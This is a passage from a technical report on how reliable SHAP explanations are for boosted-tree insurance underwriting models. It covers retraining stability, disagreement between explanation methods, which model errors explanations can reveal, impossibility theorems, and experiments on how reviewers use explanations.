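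Retraining with a different seed changes the most important inputs less for boosted trees than for neural networks. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models and compared their lists of the five most important inputs across 190 pairs of seeds. The average overlap (the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.38 for a neural network. Two lists that share four of their five inputs have an overlap of 0.67, so most pairs of boosted models differed by at most one input.

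Lin and Wang's results and the freight results concern whole-model summaries, which smooth out some of the variation by averaging over many cases. Caraker and colleagues argue that the rankings for individual cases are on average at least as unstable as the summaries. To check whether applicants' explanations stay the same after retraining, a validator has to compare explanations for the same applicants before and after.

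### A boosted model and a linear model that agree

An insurer might switch from logistic regression to boosted trees and find that both models recommend declining the same applicant. Thackshanaramana studied whether models that agree on a prediction also agree on its explanation. He trained XGBoost, two other boosted-tree programs, random forests and logistic regression on 24 datasets and kept the cases in which all five models predicted the same outcome. He then compared how the models ranked the inputs, two models at a time, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

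In 35.4% of them, the rankings differed substantially, which he defined as a rank correlation below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The average depended heavily on which models he compared:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosted-tree models | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| A boosted-tree model and a random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| A tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

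In 76.8% of comparisons, the explanations differed in at least one of the top three inputs, which a reviewer would see first. For 200 people in census data, the explanations attributed XGBoost's income predictions mainly to marital status, family relationship and occupation, but attributed logistic regression's predictions to education, sex and age.

"The same prediction" here means only that both models reached the same yes-or-no decision. One might give an applicant a 55% chance of a decline and the other 95%, so it is less surprising that their explanations differ. Thackshanaramana also used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression. These methods can fill in unknown inputs differently, which may explain part of the difference.

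A second experiment used the same training data for every model. Explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.369, while those from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap, but the two XGBoost models were probably identical. He reports using default settings, and with those settings changing the seed does not change an XGBoost model. The experiment supports a difference between model types, but it cannot show that explanations stay the same after retraining on new data.

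He also offers a theorem. If the real relationship between inputs and outcomes contains an interaction, it holds that tree and linear models will continue to explain their shared predictions differently, however much data they have. The argument has several weak points:

- To show that two tree models will agree, the proof relies on SHAP values depending only on how a model turns inputs into outputs. By that reasoning, a tree model and a linear model with the same outputs would also have the same SHAP values. The gap can arise only if their scores differ behind the matching yes-or-no answers.
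- SHAP values do not always depend only on the outputs. In the earlier example of insulin and tablets, two trees gave everyone the same score but had different path-dependent values.
- The theorem also claims that the gap disappears if there are no interactions. But suppose both very low and very high BMI raise the risk, regardless of the other inputs. Trees can learn this curve, while a linear model that takes BMI as a single number has to draw a straight line, so the two will explain an underweight applicant differently.
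- Thackshanaramana considers the assumption of an interaction mild, because virtually every real dataset with correlated inputs would meet it. Correlation does not imply interaction, though. Age and blood pressure can rise together and still have effects that simply add up.

The measured gap does not depend on the theorem. Because of this gap, an insurer that replaces a linear model with boosted trees should expect many explanations to change even where the recommendations do not. Replacing one boosted-tree program with another should change fewer explanations, but with a correlation of about 0.7, the main reason given for a decision can still differ.

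### A BMI of 31.9 or 32.1

Trees change their output abruptly at each split, and SHAP values can do the same. The small tree from the TreeSHAP example splits applicants with high HbA1c at a BMI of 32. Take one of them whose BMI is either just below or just above that threshold:

| BMI | Tree's output | HbA1c | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.9 | 0.2 | +0.32 | −0.12 |
| 32.1 | 0.6 | +0.48 | +0.12 |

For someone 1.75 metres tall, the difference is about 600 grams, less than many people's weight varies in a day. It reverses the sign of the BMI bar and makes the HbA1c bar 50% longer, although the blood test result is the same. The HbA1c bar grows because SHAP credits HbA1c with part of its interaction with BMI.

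In this case, the explanation is correct because the model treats the two applicants differently. A full model has hundreds of trees with different thresholds, so its steps are usually smaller. But thresholds can cluster where past underwriters changed their decisions. If an input is close to one of these clusters, the reviewer can treat its bar with more caution or ask for a new measurement. Validators can find these cases by changing each measurement by its normal error and recomputing the score and SHAP values.

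### When explanation methods disagree

Before these studies of SHAP, researchers worried about conflicting explanations mostly compared different methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when the top inputs, their order or their signs differed, but generally not when the exact numbers did, because the methods use different scales. One recalled bankruptcy counting towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

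Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the explanations often disagreed. They showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. Some of the six methods need gradients, which boosted trees do not provide, so an insurer using boosted trees would have fewer methods to choose from. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. People would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

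Insurers can avoid much of the problem by choosing one method and its settings before reviewing individual cases. Otherwise, a developer could try several and keep whichever best supports the recommendation. A model's owner can also deliberately produce misleading attributions, so an explanation from an interested party needs independent checks even if it is stable.

### Records, repeated runs and ties

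The simplest safeguard is to save everything needed to reproduce an explanation: the model version, the actual background rows, the software version and settings, the applicant's inputs and the resulting SHAP values. If an applicant complains a year later, the insurer can explain the original decision with the original model. Running the current model on the old file would explain a new output that wasn't used in that decision.

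Using the same background rows for everyone also makes applicants' bars comparable, but it repeats any sampling error instead of removing it. If the average age in a fixed sample is 1.4 years too high, every applicant's age bar in the earlier example will be about 0.06 too low, and repeated runs will never reveal the error. The insurer should use a large sample, or all the training data if computing time allows, and change the background rows only when it releases a new model version.

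Repeating exact TreeSHAP with the same model and background produces the same numbers, so a useful test has to vary something. A validator can draw new background samples to measure the noise from the background, and retrain the model on resampled data to measure how much explanations depend on the particular training cases. In this invented example, five retrained models explain the same applicant:

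| Model | HbA1c | BMI | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

HbA1c leads BMI by 0.15 on average, but the gap has a standard deviation of 0.24 and BMI comes first in two of the five models, so the screen should show them as roughly equal. BMI leads blood pressure by 0.59, with a standard deviation of only 0.10, so the reviewer can rely on that order. A reasonable rule is to rank one input above another only if the gap is at least twice its standard deviation. In tests by Caraker and colleagues on six datasets, each of the 228 pairs of inputs that met roughly this threshold swapped places in fewer than 5% of comparisons. With only five models, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so borderline pairs are better shown as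 ties.

Caraker and colleagues recommend a weaker test. They divide the average gap by its standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of models) and treat the order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. This tests whether the average gap differs from zero, not whether the next model will keep the same order. By their formula, a pair that just passes with 25 models would still be reversed in about 35% of individual models. An insurer that uses a single model should compare the gap with the standard deviation.

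Their other remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 models. On real data, the order takes more models to settle than their summary suggests. For the two measurements of cell nuclei, it still changed in 30% of comparisons with averages of 25 models. It never changed with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. The averaged values also do not add up to the score of the one model that made the recommendation. They would if the insurer averaged the log-odds of all 25 models and based its recommendations on that average, but it would then have to run and maintain 25 models.

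## Which model errors an explanation can reveal

With a SHAP display, a reviewer can compare the applicant's values with the original documents, and the size and direction of each contribution with medical knowledge. An error becomes visible when either comparison shows a mismatch. The display does not reveal errors that arise because relevant information never reached the model, or errors where the contributions look the same as they would for a sound recommendation.

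| Error | Can SHAP values reveal it? | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or wrongly extracted value | Often, if its bar is long | The original document |
| Input recorded after the outcome | Yes, in a whole-model summary | The date when staff filled in the field |
| Relation with the wrong sign | Yes, to someone who knows the right sign | Medical evidence and the history of the training cases |
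| Relevant fact missing from the inputs | No | The full file and a list of the model's inputs |
| Applicant unlike the training data | Rarely | A count of similar training cases |
| Bias copied from past decisions | Rarely | Outcome data and comparisons between groups |

### A wrong value in the file

Suppose a clerk swaps two digits and enters an applicant's height as 1.57 metres instead of 1.75. At 82 kg, the applicant's BMI becomes 33.3 instead of 26.8. The display shows a long bar for BMI with the value 33.3 beside it, so the reviewer knows that this input, out of perhaps 20, is worth checking. But 33.3 is an ordinary BMI, so the reviewer needs the medical report with the correct height to find the mistake.

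SHAP helps much less with mistakes that shorten a bar. If the clerk overlooks the rare diagnosis from the earlier example, the reviewer sees a bar of −0.03 instead of +3.0, or no bar on a chart of the top ten inputs. The model will probably recommend cover, so the file may not reach a reviewer.

The same applies when a language model extracts the data from medical records. It might attribute a father's diabetes to the applicant, or turn "no evidence of cancer" into a cancer diagnosis. In the first case, the display would show "Diabetes: yes" with a contribution of, say, +1.1, and the entry would look as reliable as a laboratory result. The reviewer needs to see the sentence the entry came from. If the software missed a diagnosis, there is no sentence to show, and only someone who reads the records will find the diagnosis.

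There is a little evidence from insurance that explanations expose such mistakes. Wang reports that explanations highlighted data issues, human errors and inconsistencies in the Lloyd's project. She gives no examples or counts, so it is unclear what the errors were or whether ordinary data checks would also have found them.

### A field filled in too late

Some fields in an old file contain information that nobody had when the application arrived. Suppose underwriters enter a reinsurer's reference number after they refer a difficult case. In the training data, 90% of declined applicants have a reference number, compared with 2% of the others. If 7.2% of applicants were declined, as in the Lloyd's data, the probability of a decline is about 78% with a reference number and 0.8% without one.

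New applicants never have a number when the model scores them. A model that relied on this field alone would give each of them a 0.8% probability of a decline and recommend cover. Its test results would still look excellent, because the test cases come from the same completed files.

A whole-model summary of the training data would expose the problem, since an administrative field would rank above every diagnosis. The reviewer of a live file would see only a blank field with a bar of about −0.5, the same as on every other file, so the validator should catch this error. The validator also needs to know when staff fill in each field, because some cases are less obvious. For example, the number of doctor's reports on file looks like medical information but may grow because an underwriter is already worried.

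### Asthma that seemed to protect patients

The best-known case of a relation with the wrong sign comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, one of which gave asthma patients a lower risk of dying.

Caruana and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and fewer of them died because of the treatment they received there. Sending these patients home because a model rated them "low risk" would have put them in danger. The researchers decided against a more accurate neural network, partly because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody would notice.

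Caruana and colleagues used a model that graphs each input's effect separately, so doctors could see the reversed effect of asthma and remove it. SHAP can expose the same error in boosted trees, where asthma would appear as a negative bar in the files of patients with asthma.

An insurer could make a similar mistake by training a model on deaths among its policyholders. Suppose its underwriters accepted only heart-attack survivors whose later medical tests were excellent, and these people died less often than the average policyholder. The model could learn that a heart attack lowers the risk of death. Accuracy tests would not show the error, because the insurer has no death records for the survivors it refused.

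An underwriter who distrusts the negative bar still has to rule out harmless reasons for it, such as background data made up of people with worse heart disease. A dependence plot would show whether the sign is negative for everyone with the condition. To find out why, the validator has to learn how the insurer selected the people in the training data.

### A fact the model never received

Suppose a doctor's letter mentions that the applicant is waiting for a biopsy result. The model has no input for pending tests, so the display has no bar for the biopsy. The bars still add up to the score, so the display looks complete even though the most important fact in the file is missing.

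Reviewers can notice a blank field more easily than a question that the insurer never turned into an input, because only the blank field can appear in the explanation. XGBoost sends applicants with a missing value down one of the two branches at each split on that field, so a missing cholesterol result can have its own bar, which the screen can label "missing".

The reviewer can find the biopsy only by reading the letter. A list of what the model does not use, such as pending tests and free-text notes, would help the reviewer decide where to look. Finding information the model lacks may be the best reason to have a person review the file at all, and a reviewer who looks only at the model's inputs cannot do this.

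### An applicant unlike the training data

A boosted-tree model will score any applicant, however unusual. An underwriter would treat two otherwise identical applicants with BMIs of 43 and 65 very differently. But if the highest BMI threshold in any of the model's trees is 42, no split separates them, so they will get the same score and the same SHAP values.

Unusual combinations of features are harder to spot. A model's training data may include many 24-year-olds and many kidney transplant patients, but no 24-year-old with a transplant. The SHAP bars for such an applicant's age and transplant look just as reliable as they would if the data included thousands of similar applicants.

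Rating classes can also be rare. Wang's training data included only three applicants with a 325% loading and one with a 375% loading, so the model had almost no examples of those classes to learn from.

The reviewer needs to know how many similar applicants were in the training data and whether any of this applicant's values fall outside the range of that data. Retraining the model several times can also help, because widely different scores for the same applicant suggest that the model is unreliable for that applicant. But similar scores do not prove that it is reliable, since every version was trained on data with the same gap.

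### Past bias with ordinary-looking bars

Suppose underwriters used to charge a heavy loading for any history of depression, even a single mild episode ten years ago, although the medical evidence did not justify it. A model trained on their decisions adds 0.9 to the score for a loading for such an episode. The display shows this as a positive bar, but an underwriter who learned the job at the same company expects a positive bar there and so may not recognize the error.

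This bias and the reversed heart-attack effect both come from the training data. Underwriters are likely to notice the reversed effect because it contradicts their beliefs, but they are likely to miss the bias because the model reproduces what they already believe. A reviewer with a different medical background might object to the bar that shows the bias. If the bias acts through proxy features, even that reviewer may see nothing to object to.

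Accuracy tests often count the old decisions as correct, so the insurer needs medical evidence, any claims data it has, and the group comparisons described earlier.

### When the bars match the reviewer's expectations

A SHAP display can look sensible even when a biopsy result is missing, the applicant is unusual, or the model has copied a bias. A sensible display is therefore weak evidence that the recommendation is right, and the evidence is weaker the more often wrong recommendations also come with sensible displays.

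In the Lloyd's test set, underwriters had disagreed with 29 (18%) of the model's 160 recommendations to decline. Suppose the explanation looks sensible for 95% of the correct recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones (both percentages are invented).

| Explanation | Correct declines | Wrong declines | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sensible | 124 | 23 | 16% |
| Looks odd | 7 | 6 | 47% |

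With these figures, the chance of an error is 18% before the reviewer sees the explanation, 16% if the explanation looks sensible, and 47% if it looks odd. A reviewer should therefore investigate odd explanations but be only slightly more confident in the other decisions. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers actually behave this way.

An explanation can sound convincing without any connection to the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the example of a provider who invents a plausible reason without looking at the model. They call such an explanation trivial because it would be the same for every possible model and so rules none out. SHAP values do depend on the model, but reviewers judge whether the values are plausible mostly from their own beliefs.

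### Two conditions, either of which is enough

Even when the data and the model are sound, an input's SHAP value is not how much the score would change without that input, as the HbA1c and BMI example showed. The difference between the two amounts can also matter for the underwriting decision.

Suppose a model declines any applicant who has condition A, condition B or both. Each condition affects half of all applicants, independently of the other. The output is 1 for a decline and 0 otherwise, so the base value is 0.75.

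For an applicant with both conditions, knowing about either one raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. The condition that becomes known first adds 0.25, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each condition a SHAP value of 0.125. Yet if the reviewer discovers that one condition was a clerical error, the model still declines because of the other, and the outcome changes only if both are removed.

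An applicant who has only condition A gets 0.375 for A and −0.125 for not having B. For this applicant, removing A does reverse the decision. The bar for A is positive in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell from its direction whether correcting A would reverse the decision.

An input can also have no bar even though changing it would change the score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) constructs a small model where this happens. With its inputs relabelled for underwriting, the model gives a score of 1 to every applicant who has had a full heart examination. Without an examination, the score is 1.5 for applicants with a family history of heart disease and −0.5 for the rest. The four combinations of examination and family history are equally common.

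An applicant with both an examination and a family history has a score of 1, and the base value is 0.75. The examination adds 0.25 if it becomes known first and subtracts 0.25 if it becomes known last, so its SHAP value is zero. Family history gets the entire 0.25 difference between the score and the base value. But changing the family history would leave this applicant's score at 1, while removing the examination would raise it to 1.5. A reviewer who judged importance by the length of each input's bar would wrongly pick family history over the examination.

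### Irrelevant inputs with long bars

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that such cases make Shapley values unfit for explaining models. Their argument starts from a logical definition of relevance. A set of inputs is sufficient if holding them at the applicant's values guarantees the same output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were dropped, and irrelevant otherwise.

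They study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and treat every combination of inputs as equally common. One of their examples works like a check on smoking, again with invented labels. The model flags a file if the applicant claims to be a non-smoker and exactly one of three other sources suggests smoking. If the applicant claims to be a non-smoker and none of the three sources suggests smoking, the model does not flag the file.

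The three sources together guarantee this result, because the model never flags a file in which no source suggests smoking, whatever the applicant claims. The claim is therefore irrelevant, but it gets the longest bar, at +0.17, while each of the three sources gets −0.12. Its bar is positive because the model flags only people who claim to be non-smokers, so knowing that the applicant makes this claim raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

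Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no inputs whose output varies. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input had a longer bar than a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant input had the longest bar.

These percentages overstate how often individual cases go wrong, because a function counts if it goes wrong for just one of its 16 combinations. By the paper's own counts, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at most about 10% of all cases and had the longest bar in at most 0.2%. Most of the functions are also arbitrary patterns that no insurer's data would produce. The counts prove that the problem exists but do not estimate how often underwriters would meet it.

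Létoffé and colleagues give examples with continuous inputs and outputs to answer the objection that the argument holds only for toy models with yes-or-no inputs. They also quote a defence of SHAP that cites its wide use and role in scientific discoveries, and respond that popularity does not establish rigour. Other researchers suggest having experts check SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone for complex models.

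A better defence is that SHAP correctly measures how far the applicant's claim moves the expected output, which is different from measuring relevance. It was never meant to identify sufficient sets. This defence answers the mathematical objection, but it does little to help a reviewer who wants to know which inputs the decision depends on.

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to v(S), the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, rather than to Shapley's formula. They replace v(S) with a function that is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it is not. Each condition in the two-condition example then gets 0.5. In the heart example, the examination gets 1 and family history gets 0, which matches how the model treats this applicant.

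In tests on three datasets with XGBoost models, the corrected values and ordinary SHAP ranked inputs very differently. Their average agreement was between 0.05 and 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. The tests do not show which ranking would help a reviewer more. The corrected values can never be negative, which is a serious drawback for underwriting because they could not show that a model lowers its risk estimate because of asthma or a heart attack.

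### Same bar, opposite effects of losing weight

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) reaches a broader conclusion with a different argument. It examines whether someone who sees only the SHAP values can tell how the model's output would change if one input changed. An invented example shows why this is difficult. Two models use only BMI, and the applicant's BMI is 34.

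| BMI | Share of background data | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 28 | 50% | −0.36 | −0.84 |
| 28 to 33 | 30% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Above 33 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both models have a base value of 0 and give the applicant a score of 0.6, so BMI gets a bar of +0.6 in both. If the applicant's BMI fell to 31, the score would drop to 0.2 in model 1 but rise to 1.0 in model 2. The reviewer can't tell from the bar which would happen.

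The theorem covers every explanation method with two properties. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency condition. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects, each input's contribution depends on its own effect alone. SHAP has both. There are also two assumptions about the setting:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the background data lie outside the range of changes being considered.
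- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues can take any behaviour near the applicant's value and find a model that combines it with any SHAP value they like. They do this by adjusting the model's scores elsewhere, as the scores for BMIs below 28 do in the table. It follows that any rule for telling two behaviours apart from the SHAP values satisfies

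specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a rule uses SHAP values to predict whether losing weight raises or lowers the score. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model in which losing weight lowers the score, then it is right at most 20% of the time for some models in which losing weight raises it. Someone who ignored the SHAP values and randomly guessed "lowers" 80% of the time would do just as well.

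This result concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that SHAP misleads people about a typical model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They raised and lowered one input at a time and checked whether its SHAP value predicted which change increased the output. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular datasets, simpler methods that examine only small changes to the case sometimes did much better.

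The evidence is less direct for boosted trees, which Bilodeau and colleagues did not test. The theorem as stated also requires straight-line pieces, while trees produce steps. But the BMI example uses only steps, so the same difficulty can arise in trees.

SHAP meets the theorem's two requirements, but the theorem shows that meeting them does not make it a reliable guide to the effects of changing the input. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

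*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes a model that explains itself through groups of inputs, objects that the theorem assumes complex functions and offers no clear way forward. It reports an impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated inputs, and recommends assigning contributions to groups rather than to individual inputs. The objection about the way forward is only partly fair, because Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with changed inputs and prove that enough runs will show whether an input matters. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time. For boosted trees, testing one input takes far fewer runs, because the score can change only at the thresholds in the trees.

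Günther and colleagues also find that SHAP explanations are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. They start with all the models that could have given the applicant this score, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less complex as a group than the original set, measured by how well they can fit random labels.

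This is only partly reassuring for insurers, because although the trees in a boosted model are usually shallow, hundreds of them added together can behave like one very deep tree. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers also disclose how simple or stable the model is, or provide explanations for a whole region around the applicant. In the BMI example, the SHAP values of applicants with BMIs between 28 and 33 would distinguish the two models.

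### What the model used, what causes the risk and what would change the decision

Suppose the display shows +0.4 for blood-pressure medicine. Someone could take this to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | In this case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the input | The medicine on file raised the score | Interventional SHAP values |
| The input causes the risk | The medicine makes an early death more likely | Medical studies |
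| Changing the input would change the decision | Without the medicine on file, the model would recommend cover | Running the model again |

The bar supports only the claim about how the model uses the input. The medical claim is probably false, because doctors prescribe the medicine to people who already have high blood pressure, and the medicine lowers their risk. The prescription can still be useful to the model as a sign of high blood pressure. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with causation is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

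A SHAP value can also mislead a reviewer about whether a prescription changed the decision. Suppose the model recommends a decline for any score above 0, the applicant scores 0.3, and the prescription's SHAP value is 0.4. Subtracting that value gives −0.1, which suggests that the applicant would get cover without the prescription. But if the file also contains a blood-pressure reading of 158 mmHg, the model may have nearly the same information without the prescription, and rerunning it might give 0.25, which is still a decline. A reviewer who suspects that the prescription belongs to another patient should therefore correct the entry and rerun the model, or use a display that already includes the results of such reruns.

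Rerunning the model with one corrected entry is still no basis for advice to the applicant. If the applicant actually stopped taking the medicine, their blood pressure would probably rise, and their risk of a stroke would rise with it. Their next application would then contain a higher reading as well as no prescription, so the score might go up.

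## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers

A SHAP display can reveal some of a model's errors, but a reviewer still has to notice them and change the decision. Researchers have studied how people respond to such explanations in fraud review, credit, job counselling and car pricing. The people and tasks differ from those in insurance underwriting, so the results can only suggest what underwriters might do.

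### Errors fixed and errors added

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations to accept or decline, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers override 50 of the wrong recommendations, but also 60 of the correct ones. The insurer ends up with 890 correct decisions, 10 fewer than if it had followed the model every time.

An explanation can change how often reviewers override correct and wrong recommendations. The table adds two invented explanations to the example.

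| | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | Correct recommendations overridden (of 900) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Review without explanations | 50 | 60 | 890 |
| Review with explanation A | 30 | 20 | 910 |
| Review with explanation B | 70 | 120 | 850 |

Experiments need to report error detection as well as accuracy, because an explanation can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose explanation A makes reviewers trust the model more. They catch fewer of its errors, but their accuracy rises because the model is usually right. With explanation B, they catch more errors but their accuracy falls. An insurer that worries most about wrongful declines might still prefer B.

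The comparison also depends on how often the model is wrong. If half of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and reviewers overrode the same percentages as in the table, they would make 639 correct decisions with explanation A and 783 with explanation B. Experiments can contain far more model errors than live work, because researchers need enough errors to study. This makes scepticism look more valuable than it would be in underwriting. Many experiments also offer only two answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always fixes it, while an underwriter can replace one wrong loading with another.

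Experiments need to measure reviewers' confidence and speed separately. Higher confidence helps if it rises for the decisions reviewers get right, because an insurer could then send the doubtful ones for a second opinion. If it rises equally for right and wrong decisions, the increase doesn't help the insurer choose which ones to send. Faster reviews save money, but reviewers can become faster by checking less.

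### Eight versions of SHAP in 3,735 reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, to review cases with and without SHAP values. Participants judged each case as "risk" or "no risk". The study collected 3,735 reviews, or about 100 per person. Some cases were card payments from a real fraud-detection system, and the others came from public data on credit, income and risky pregnancies.

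The screen showed the model's score, where that score ranked among other cases, and the data. An explanation added a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and reason codes based on them. The researchers used eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in unknown inputs, and kept the same layout for all of them. Participants rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The analysis adjusted for case difficulty and differences in experience.

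The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct decision with and without an explanation. If people are right in 80% of cases without one, their odds are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.19 would raise those odds to 4.76 to 1, or 83% correct, and one of 0.76 would lower them to 3.04 to 1, or 75% correct. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors because the paper shows its own ranges only in a chart.

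| How SHAP filled in unknown inputs | Accuracy (± standard error) | 95% range for accuracy | Confidence (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 0.71 to 1.52 | 1.20 ± 0.15 |
| Average value | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 0.71 to 1.55 | 1.49 ± 0.19 |
| Evenly from a fixed range | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.58 to 1.22 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| Interventional | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 0.53 to 1.09 | 1.11 ± 0.14 |
| Each input drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 0.81 to 1.74 | 1.20 ± 0.16 |
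| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 0.68 to 1.44 | 1.58 ± 0.20 |
| Values that change the prediction | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 0.69 to 1.50 | 1.55 ± 0.20 |
| Cases with selected model scores | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.54 to 1.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, since all eight ranges include 1. Three versions clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. If participants had felt strongly confident in half of the cases without an explanation, these versions would have raised that share to about 60%. The odds ratio of 1.30 in the last row is also significant by the usual test, but not by a stricter one that allows for eight comparisons.

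Explanations did not save time either. The median review took 0% to 16% longer with an explanation than without one, depending on the version. Participants became faster with practice but not more accurate. The five professional analysts were about 12% faster at the median than the other participants and no more accurate, but five people are too few to say much about the profession.

Participants found some versions much clearer than others, rating the one that draws each input separately highest and the one that uses zeros lowest. Technical measures of explanation quality did not predict these ratings. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs tended to leave people less confident, though developers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. An insurer therefore can't rely on software tests alone to choose a display for its reviewers.

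### Benefits too small to detect

If people are right in 80% of cases without an explanation, as before, the 95% range for the version that draws each input separately would run from 77% to 87%. The experiment can therefore neither confirm nor rule out a modest gain of five points, which would be valuable to an insurer. Narrowing the range to two points either way would take roughly 3,000 reviews for each version, and the same number without explanations.

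The result for interventional SHAP is less encouraging, with the lowest accuracy estimate of the eight. In theory, this version suits underwriting reviewers because it describes how the model uses the inputs on file. But from the same starting point of 80%, its range runs from 68% to 81%, which allows a large loss but only a very small gain. The estimate could be low by chance, especially since it is the lowest of eight. Even so, an insurer should test interventional SHAP on its own reviewers before assuming that a better description of the model leads to better decisions.

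Participants also saw only approximate SHAP values, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to produce within milliseconds. The top input matched that of a slower reference calculation 80% of the time for interventional SHAP, 63% for conditional SHAP and 53% for the version based on values that change the prediction. The two least accurate approximations were among the three that raised confidence most. Insurers can avoid these approximation errors by using exact TreeSHAP, but the experiment cannot show whether exact values would have led to better decisions.

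The paper warns that explanations can increase trust without improving decisions, which it calls automation bias. The confidence results support this warning, but they are not direct evidence of overreliance because the researchers compared confidence with overall accuracy, not with how often people followed a wrong score.

Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. This gives them a commercial interest in the subject, although a finding that explanations do not improve accuracy is unlikely to help sell such software. The authors have published the measurements, so others can check the analysis.

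### Starting from the model's score

An older experiment gives firmer evidence against a large benefit, at least for students. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 undergraduates whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. The students judged ten cases twice, first with the data and the model's score and then with SHAP values added.

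The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The researchers also ran an equivalence test to check whether the true difference was smaller than five percentage points, a limit they chose in advance, and the difference passed. Five points can still matter, since they would amount to eight of the 160 recommended declines in the Lloyd's test set. The design may also have hidden some of the effect, because students might not have wanted to change an answer they had just given.

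A second experiment avoided that problem by showing all the information at once. In it, 57 people, mostly graduate and PhD students, checked predictions about pupils' mathematics results. Again there was no reliable difference, but the 95% range for the odds ratio ran from about 0.5 to 2.6. Because that range is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm, the result adds little to the first experiment.

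The SHAP explanations drew people's attention to some inputs but did not make their final judgements more accurate. For one pupil, SHAP gave a large value to the number of absences, and 11 of the 29 participants who saw the explanation mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. Weerts and colleagues found no case in which seeing SHAP made people stop considering an input.

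The written reflections from the first experiment suggest a reason. Apart from the data, the students mentioned the model's score more often than any other evidence. They took a sensible explanation as a sign that the prediction was right, and typically adjusted the score a little when the explanation seemed odd. One group, for example, thought that a probability was too low because SHAP showed a capital gain reducing it. Someone who starts from the score and makes small adjustments will probably miss errors that call for ignoring the score.

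The fraud experiment fits this account. The further the model's score was from the truth, the less likely people were to decide correctly, with an odds ratio of 0.19 per unit of error. People may have followed bad scores, but the model may also have failed on cases that were hard for everyone. We can't tell from the odds ratio which explanation is right.

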